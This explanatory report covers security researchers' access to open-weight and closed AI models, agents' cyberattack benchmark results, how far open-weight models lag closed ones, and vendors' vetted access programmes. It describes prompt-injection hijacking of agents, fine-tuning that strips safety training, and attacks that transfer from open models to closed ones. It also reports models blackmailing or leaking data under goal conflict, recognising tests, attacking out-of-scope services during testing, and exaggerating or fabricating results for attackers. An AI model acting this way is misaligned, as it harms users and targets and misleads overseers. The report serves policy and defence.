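# Access to open-weight and closed AI models for security research on agent misuse and vulnerabilities

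## What do security researchers want access to, and what does each kind of access allow?

Access to AI models for security research means the terms on which people who look for weaknesses in computer systems may use, inspect or alter those models. Those terms have become contentious because the best models are now good at security work, and both attackers and defenders can use them for it.

These weaknesses are mostly vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that could let someone break its security. An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability to break in. An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training and determine how the model answers. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes that file, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer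 or an approved host, and users reach it through a chat window or a programming interface (an API).

A model that only reads and writes text can give advice, but to act it needs a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and permissions. Together they make an agent, which takes many steps towards a goal using tools such as a terminal or a browser. Models differ in how much help they need from a harness. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its earlier Claude models had struggled at the video game Pokémon FireRed even with a harness full of helpful tools, while Claude Fable 5 finished the game with a harness that gave it only the screen image. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that changing the harness can change performance significantly even when the model stays the same. A test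 score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a researcher who knows only which model was tested cannot fully interpret it.

### Finding bugs and testing models

Researchers want access for two different purposes. One is bug-finding, in which they have the model search a program for vulnerabilities. OpenAI did this with its GPT-5.6-Cyber model and found a high-severity flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. OpenAI's researchers checked the finding and reported it to Google through coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling a system's owner about a flaw and allowing time for a fix before publishing it. They used the model as a tool and didn't need to know how it worked internally.

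In model testing, researchers study the model or agent itself. Some test how much it would help an attacker. Others study hijacking, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as an attacker planting instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a code repository. The agent may then send out its user's private data or download and run malicious code. The attacker does not need to break into the user's computer, because the agent already has the permissions its user gave it.

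Agents can also exceed their assigned scope without an attacker. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked data when researchers put the models' goals in conflict. The models could also distinguish a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

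A draft cybersecurity profile from NIST divides the field similarly, into using AI for defence, securing AI systems, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Bug-finding is part of using AI for defence, and model testing supports the other two.

The access researchers want depends on their purpose. Researchers who use a model to find bugs mostly want the strongest one available, without refusals. Those who test the model itself may accept a weaker one that they can inspect and modify, or may need the exact product the public uses, including its safeguards.

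### One request, two uses

Both purposes involve dual use, the property of serving both defence and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might type it before patching a product, and an intruder might type it about somebody else's code while looking for a way in. A correct answer would be the same in both cases. The cases differ in who owns the code and what happens afterwards, neither of which appears in the request.

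Developers of closed models restrict security requests through refusals and classifiers. A refusal occurs when a model declines a request because it was trained to, and the tendency to refuse is stored in its weights. A classifier is a separate automatic filter that flags or blocks requests and answers. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and also runs classifiers that look for signs of suspicious activity. When Anthropic's classifiers on Fable 5 detected a request related to cybersecurity, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Reuters that this would happen to a college student asking for help to find vulnerabilities in a software package, the news site teiss reported. OpenAI acknowledges that such restrictions have caused friction for people working in good faith.

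A researcher who downloads an open-weight model gets its trained refusals but none of the classifiers that a developer might run on its own servers. When a researcher tests a closed model through its public service, either safeguard can stop a request, and the researcher often cannot tell which one did.

### From the public service to the weights

Researchers can be given more access than a chat window provides without receiving a copy of the weights. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts access into five forms: sending prompts and reading the answers, training the model further, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and obtaining background information such as the training data. Bucknall and Trager drew on Toby Shevlane's idea of structured access, a "controlled interaction between an AI system and its user" that prevents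 harmful use and stops the user from copying or modifying the system to escape the controls. They recommended giving each researcher the least access that the project needs.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes its terms from software testing. With black-box access a tester sees only inputs and outputs, with grey-box access some of the internals, and with white-box access the whole system. The paper adds outside-the-box access, which covers documents, source code, data and the developer's own test results. Both papers concern AI safety research and audits in general, but security work fits their schemes fairly well. The access it uses falls into five levels, ordered roughly from shallow to deep. The order is not strict because Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put its simpler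 forms under grey-box.

Using the **public service** with every safeguard switched on, testers can see how the product people use responds when, for instance, a web page contains hostile instructions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, mainly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice and querying carries fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but object to relying on them alone. Queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

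Safeguards also hide a model's abilities. When Anthropic ran cyber evaluations on Fable 5 with the classifiers set to block, the model made no progress on the tasks, so the result reflected the classifiers and not the model's skill. This level of access adds risk because many people have it. Anyone with an account can look for prompts that get past the safeguards, and, as Bucknall and Trager point out, a rival can train a cheaper model on the answers.

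A developer can offer less access than this and still help people find bugs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning product that runs a restricted model over a customer's code and returns findings and suggested patches. Customers cannot send requests to the model, so a malicious customer has little chance to steer it. This is enough for much bug-finding, but researchers testing the model itself would learn almost nothing from it.

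Companies offer **a service with fewer safeguards** to users they have vetted, mainly so that the model refuses fewer of their requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three settings: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to be significantly more capable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page likewise describes Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations, and Fable 5.2, for everyone, as the same underlying model.

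With this level of access, a bug-finder can test whether a suspected vulnerability is real by having the model build an exploit against an isolated copy of the software, and can then check that the patch stops the exploit. A model tester can study what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards. For that purpose, Charnock and colleagues also list "helpful-only" models, which were never trained to decline harmful requests. They warn that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help carry out a cyberattack.

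**Fine-tuning** a model means training it further on one's own examples. It lets researchers test whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model not to display it. In studies collected by Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures, which suggests that the ability often survives. Prompting alone cannot test this as directly. One academic told Bucknall and Trager that without a practical way to fine-tune, "I basically won't be able to do the project".

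A fine-tuning experiment that uncovers a dormant ability is dangerous because it also produces a working model with that ability. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning can detect abuse and revoke access, as Toh and Jain (2026) observe in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. It can do neither when researchers fine-tune downloaded weights.

**Internal signals and logs.** To produce an answer, a model computes many intermediate values, called activations, and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The classifiers around it also produce outputs. When an agent fails to break into a simulated server during a test, the task may have been too hard, the agent may have refused, or a filter may have stopped it. A company that mistakes a refusal or a filter's intervention for inability will underestimate its model. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the model's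 written reasoning, which helps distinguish refusal from inability, and, at a deeper level of access, the classifiers' responses.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model that hides an aim during a test leaves the same record of behaviour as a model with no such aim. They cite an experiment in which simple detectors that read a model's activations caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. The result is encouraging, but it may overstate the method's accuracy because the researchers had built the scenarios and knew which answers were deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu think techniques for reading a model's internals are not yet mature enough to solve the problem on their own.

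Logs, the stored records of requests and answers, let researchers check whether somebody is spreading one attack over many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days partly for this reason. Outsiders can see these logs only if the developer shares them.

The risk at this level is that sensitive information could leak. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could work out a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities, and that notes on a classifier's weaknesses would help attackers who obtained them. Sharing logs could also expose customers' code and secrets.

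With **full weights**, a researcher can trace an agent's obedience to a planted instruction to particular computations inside the model. They can also search for failures systematically using gradients, which measure how a small change would alter the output. This search can find more damaging inputs than any tester would have thought to try, including some that look like gibberish to a person. Researchers and attackers can also use open models to develop attacks that work on closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were generated on an open model and then transferred.

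This level of access carries a unique risk because nobody can reverse it. Toh and Jain note that once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can no longer monitor or limit the use of that copy, revoke access to it, update its safeguards or withdraw it. Whether the benefits of open release outweigh this loss of control is a separate debate.

Casper and colleagues propose a compromise for closed models, in which outsiders run white-box analyses through an interface on the developer's servers or work under supervision on its premises. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Most outsiders who need a model's full weights have therefore had to use open-weight models. Bucknall and Trager surveyed 66 safety papers in 2023 and found that ten of the 18 by academics studied only open models, while 26 of the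 37 by company researchers used models to which they had internal access. Several academics they interviewed had dropped or narrowed projects because the open models of the time were too weak to show the behaviour they wanted to study.

Deep access is also of little use without enough time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues, who think evaluators often find only the obvious vulnerabilities in such a short period.

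### The trade-off

Wider access at any of these levels gives more defenders strong tools and lets more people check developers' claims about their models. It also means more people could use those tools to attack, and the benefits and risks do not grow at the same rate from level to level. A developer can close an account on a filtered service but cannot recall a copy of the weights. Narrow access has drawbacks too, which are easier to overlook because they fall on students, volunteer maintainers and small firms, who wait for approval while attackers use whatever they already have. Bucknall and Trager propose granting the least access that the work requires, which is a sensible starting point. This depends on someone being able to judge both what a project needs and whether the applicant is honest, and they acknowledge that deciding who belongs in which tier raises many difficult normative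 questions.

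## What can AI agents now do in cyberattacks, and how far behind are open-weight models?

Limiting who may use a closed model makes attacks harder only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. The effect of these limits therefore depends on how much of an attack the best agents can carry out, and how many months pass before an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, can do as much. Researchers mainly test agents by asking them to build a working exploit for a known vulnerability, or by placing them in a cyber range, a simulated network where they must link many steps into a complete attack.

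### From a crash to a break-in

An input that crashes a program proves that the program has a flaw, but it does not by itself give an intruder control of the machine. Turning a crash into control is hard even for specialists, and some flaws can't be exploited at all. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents succeed. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design and helped with access to their models.

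Its 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 in V8, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each task, the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to make the target run code with privileges the agent should not have. As proof, it must submit a secret string that only such code can access. A separate AI judge checks the record of the run to confirm that the agent used the assigned flaw rather than an easier one. On 58 runs labelled by human experts, one judge model matched the experts' labels on all 58 and another on 56.

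Wang and colleagues used programmes for vetted users to run the main test without the companies' cyber filters. They also turned off the target software's standard protections, then turned them back on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved.

| Model | Solved with protections off (of 898) | Still solved with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
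| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 0 |

The top two scores, 17% and 13%, probably understate what the models could do. Each model had only one attempt per task. In longer runs, Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 had stalled at about 15 tasks within the first thirty minutes. The judge also excluded successes that used a flaw other than the one assigned. GPT-5.5 took control of the target in 210 tasks but used another flaw in 90 of them, and Mythos Preview did so in 69 of its 226. Those cases don't show how serious the assigned flaw is, but an intruder could use any flaw that works. The highest possible score is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the flaws in the 898 tasks can be exploited. Across all runs, including the longer ones,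 the models solved a combined 239 tasks.

Real software, however, normally runs with standard protections on, such as placing code at unpredictable memory addresses. These protections stopped about 70% of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than 80% of GPT-5.5's. The number of exploits that still worked is a better guide to what an attacker would have achieved in practice. An attacker using the public version of GPT-5.5 would have achieved even less, because OpenAI's default filters blocked every exploit attempt the model made when Wang and colleagues switched them back on.

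### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities, which the company released in November 2026. The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

The 48.5% result and the 13% that GPT-5.5 scored in May come from different setups, so they don't establish that the success rate more than tripled in six months. OpenAI's June figure for GPT-5.5 was 25.95%, as the news site TestingCatalog reported, almost double what Wang and colleagues measured for the same model. OpenAI may have allowed more time, used a different harness, or counted break-ins through any flaw, which would have raised the original study's result to 23%. OpenAI's figures are also hard to compare with one another. It reported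 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June but only 32.1% for the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber in November. OpenAI probably changed the test in between, though the newer model may have been worse at this. The rise from 32.1% to 48.5% is the safest comparison because OpenAI published both numbers together.

OpenAI's work on Linux was harder for the agents because they had to find the flaws before they could exploit them. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes one run in which a pipeline of agents confirmed 948 vulnerabilities and wrote patches for them, for $1.2 million in API fees. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,280 per vulnerability. All 948 were privilege escalation flaws, which let someone who already has a limited account on a computer take full control of it. An attacker would need some other way to get that initial access.

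Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed 166. Because both models used the same harness, this is better evidence that the model itself improved than any comparison of ExploitGym scores from different reports. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity.

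OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the top level for cyber capability in its own risk framework. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the security lab Irregular found the model broadly comparable to GPT-6 Astra, the general model from which OpenAI made it, but stronger on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges. Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports that Astra consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones.

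OpenAI also tested whether the model attacks only permitted targets. In July, its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing on ExploitGym. The new test imitates that situation by surrounding a difficult task with services that are easy to compromise. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of those services in 0.07% of runs and GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51%. With safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero. The result is reassuring about accidents during authorised work but has little bearing on misuse, since an attacker would name the victim as the permitted target.

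### Complete attacks on simulated networks

Besides building an exploit, an intruder has to map the network, move from machine to machine and reach something worth taking, often over hours or days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses cyber ranges to measure whether agents can sustain such an attack. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

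In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's cyber range. The range is forgiving because the agent starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI's designers also built in a route to the goal. Completing the range therefore shows that an agent could attack a small, weakly defended network once inside, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent could attack a company with a security team watching.

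AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no planted route. With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models solved it in every run they completed and found attack paths AISI had not intended. GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve it in any run.

This weakens the objection that agents succeed only where someone has left clues for them. It remains unclear how well they perform against active defenders. In Irregular's evaluation, Astra had improved sharply at breaking in, but it scored 52% on evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

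### How AISI measured the lag

In July 2026 AISI published its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* To measure the lag, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results to each open-weight model and counted the months between the two releases.

The comparison used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), cryptography or attacking websites. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 for a technical person new to security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Models had five attempts at each task. The second test was The Last Ones, which each model attempted ten times with an allowance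 of 100 million tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure and bill usage.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. This was true at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

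The open-weight models did worse on the range. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not a leading cyber model even then. AISI's headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag is based on GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

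AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell why a model stalls. For example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped, perhaps because it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than it measured.

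A constant lag in months can also hide a widening difference in ability if closed models start to improve faster. The difference may have been widening in July. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all dated from February or earlier, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

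### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Within weeks, on 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and planned to publish the weights by the end of the month. AISI tested it together with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the leading American models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5.

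The difference was larger in exploit development. On ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's set of 41 recent V8 vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. Kimi K3 made partial progress on many tasks and scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

Yet Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after a closed model first did. The best closed models completed it six or seven times in ten. A single success makes little difference to an average, but it may matter more to an attacker, who can run the agent many times and needs it to work only once. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert someone, which could not happen on this range.

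Irregular saw a similar pattern on CyScenarioBench, a suite of long attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on it. Closed models began to solve some of the scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that open-weight models differ from closed ones less in basic security knowledge than in how reliably they can keep a long operation going and recover from setbacks. That would explain why AISI found a longer lag on its range than on its narrow tasks.

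By December, an open-weight model had matched a closed model released after the spring jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from three new ranges with stronger security measures than The Last Ones. AISI takes Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to represent the closed frontier of June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four and five months after Mythos 5. On a range called Doing Life, which includes real-time antivirus software, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. With so few attempts, a difference of one success does not show that either model is better, so "comparable" is accurate.

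AISI judges that the lag has broadly held since July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches a similar estimate using a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI, on which the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as high as the closed frontier had six to seven months earlier. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro failed to complete the Zero Energy range, as did Mythos 5, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solves it reliably. If a lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to this range, an open-weight model would solve it between January and April 2027. This is a rough projection from a handful of models, and a single release could make it wrong in either direction.

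### What an attack costs

Open-weight models were also much cheaper to run in AISI's July tests. A full 100-million-token run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Every run used the same number of tokens, so the differences in cost reflect only token prices.

On the narrow tasks, AISI could also account for how many tokens each model needed. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, about 2.5 times as much as the open-weight GLM-5.2 at $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. The cost ratio between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek was larger on the range, at about 71 to 1, which suggests that DeepSeek used more tokens than Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, offsetting part of its lower price per token.

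These are advertised prices from the models' own developers, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. More importantly, AISI counted only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. These tasks are likely to be easier, and the comparison leaves out money spent on failures.

In the ExploitGym results, GLM-5.1 cost less than GPT-5.5 per task attempted (an estimated $6.39 against $34.55) but more per successful exploit. GLM-5.1 solved only four tasks, so its total cost works out to about $1,430 per exploit, against about $260 for GPT-5.5.

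The low price of attacks matters once the model succeeds reasonably often. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's new ranges cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed runs, and they cost about the same, three successes in ten attempts would cost $140 each. Either amount is far less than a human expert would be paid for the same work, so cost would do little to hold back an attacker who already had access to a network as weakly protected as these ranges.

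### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers have already used agents against real organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes the best-known case. That September, the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and concluded that a group was using it to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

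Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points in each operation. It also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The agents in this campaign were a year older than those that solved Zero Energy, so current agents may not have this weakness.

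Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It could see the traffic on the accounts, so it is a good witness to what the agent did. But it published none of the technical traces that other defenders normally use to check such a report, and some security researchers criticised it for that. The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and it measures a share of the labour, not of the skill. People still chose the targets and built the system that directed the agents.

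In February 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team reported that a less skilled attacker, Russian-speaking and apparently motivated by money, had used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed settings, and tended to move on when a target was better protected. This fits the test results fairly well. AI let someone with limited ability work at a scale that would once have needed a team, but ordinary precautions still helped.

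Anthropic found the espionage campaign through activity on its own service, but no developer can see how a downloaded model is used. Investigators would have to learn of its use from a victim's systems or from a server the attacker left exposed. Threat reports from AI companies therefore probably undercount attacks that use open-weight models, so a shortage of published cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

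## How do AI companies decide who gets models with fewer cyber safeguards?

A request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether a defender or an attacker sends it, so OpenAI and Anthropic have started checking who is asking. Their trusted access programmes give vetted users a closed model with fewer cyber safeguards. Demand comes from professionals whose ordinary work triggers the safeguards. By August 2026, many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

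### From application to withdrawal

The two programmes work similarly. Individuals apply for themselves, and administrators apply for their organisations. Approval covers only a particular account, so a consultant whose employer has access can't use that access from a personal account.

Applicants then prove who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to present an original passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, and they may have to take a live selfie. A company must give its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI also verifies identity, and accepts individuals only if they are at least 18 and have a paid plan.

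Applicants next submit a statement of purpose describing their security work and how they would use the model. Anyone can write a plausible one, so Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. OpenAI considers identity, risk and intended use, along with "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

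After approval, someone often still has to turn the access on. In a large organisation, an administrator assigns it to particular people or projects. OpenAI's setting is off by default, and users of its coding tool, Codex, switch it on when they need it. The organisation's other work stays under the normal safeguards.

Both companies continue to monitor users after approving them. Anthropic requires most participants to let it store their requests and the model's answers, and its staff review activity that automated systems flag. If Anthropic sees a violation of its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Applicants it rejects can still use the public models and can reapply after seven days.

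### OpenAI: from one pilot to Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI began piloting its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026. It argued that several developers would soon offer models with strong cyber abilities, some of them open-weight, and that defenders should have OpenAI's best models first. Vetted users still could not steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. Researchers who wanted a more permissive model could only express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

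With the April expansion, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of four models it made for security work in 2026. According to Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security*, OpenAI said at the time that it wanted access to be as broad as possible without opening powerful abilities to everyone, and that it planned to adjust its safeguards as it watched how people used the models.

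With GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI was more specific about what it would still block for approved users: stealing credentials, hiding from defenders, keeping a foothold in a system, deploying malware and exploiting third-party systems. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also needed a phishing-resistant login (one that a fake website can't capture), such as a physical security key. Later that month, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to make it "more permissive and more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

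Researchers complained that refusals persisted. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access that the company introduced in August under Daybreak, its cybersecurity product line. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that OpenAI runs around a general model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. Daybreak Red adds specialised models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it released the same day.

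OpenAI measured the effect with an internal set of requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or linking several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the public safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself still refused, so professional exploit developers would gain very little from Blue. The test leaves out most of the work that Blue is meant for, such as incident response, so Blue may be much more useful overall than it was on this test.

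In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model with the top cyber rating, Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out new ways to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, has the same rating. OpenAI doesn't decide who may use a model by its rating alone, since it released Astra broadly with its standard safeguards but limited GPT-6 Cyber to vetted organisations. It mainly restricts the use of a Critical model without those safeguards.

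GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could supercharge attacks in the wrong hands, as Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported. By default, their API requests have to come from approved networks. Riley reported that OpenAI planned to extend the model to all Daybreak Red customers within weeks, and to create a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's current terms still require separate approval for the model:

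| Access | Who can have it | Main uses | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All users | Secure code review, threat modelling, patching | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting reported flaws, checking patches | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | The Blue models, the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

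Penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Red teaming is broader and imitates a real attacker to test how well an organisation would respond.

OpenAI has narrowed individuals' access. In August it said approved individuals could use both tiers, but it now accepts Red applications only from organisations, though some individuals may have access as an exception. Blue also reduces refusals less on newer models. A Blue user inside an organisation with Red approval can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra, but an independent researcher gets the same safeguards on that model as the public. On GPT-6.2 Astra, only Red reduces refusals.

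OpenAI requires individuals to have at least two secure sign-in methods, one of them a physical security key, and turns off passwords and text-message codes. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good. Organisations can instead attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing.

Approval for Daybreak doesn't by itself entitle a customer to zero data retention, under which the provider does not store requests and answers. Customers with zero data retention can use GPT-6 Cyber if they also set up a system that OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. Some safeguards remain even under Red, and OpenAI's policy forbids anyone from compromising a system without authorisation or exceeding the authorisation they have.

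### Anthropic: from Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic first gave its strongest cyber model to partners it chose. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which let them use the unreleased model for cyber defence. The partners included Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Joins Forces With Amazon, Microsoft, Apple on Cyber Defense AI* (2026).

Other organisations could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which then had a single level of access and covered Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. The security company ArmorCode joined in August so its research and engineering teams could study whether flaws were exploitable (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). In October Anthropic merged the two programmes and divided access into three tiers. Glasswing members move to the highest tier and need no new approval for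 current models.

All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but they differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the cyber safeguards. Individuals get broader model access than under OpenAI's programme, because an approved hobbyist can use the same models as a national bank's red team, though not for the same work.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
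|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations whose testers do mainly offensive work | Organisations with authority to test critical systems |
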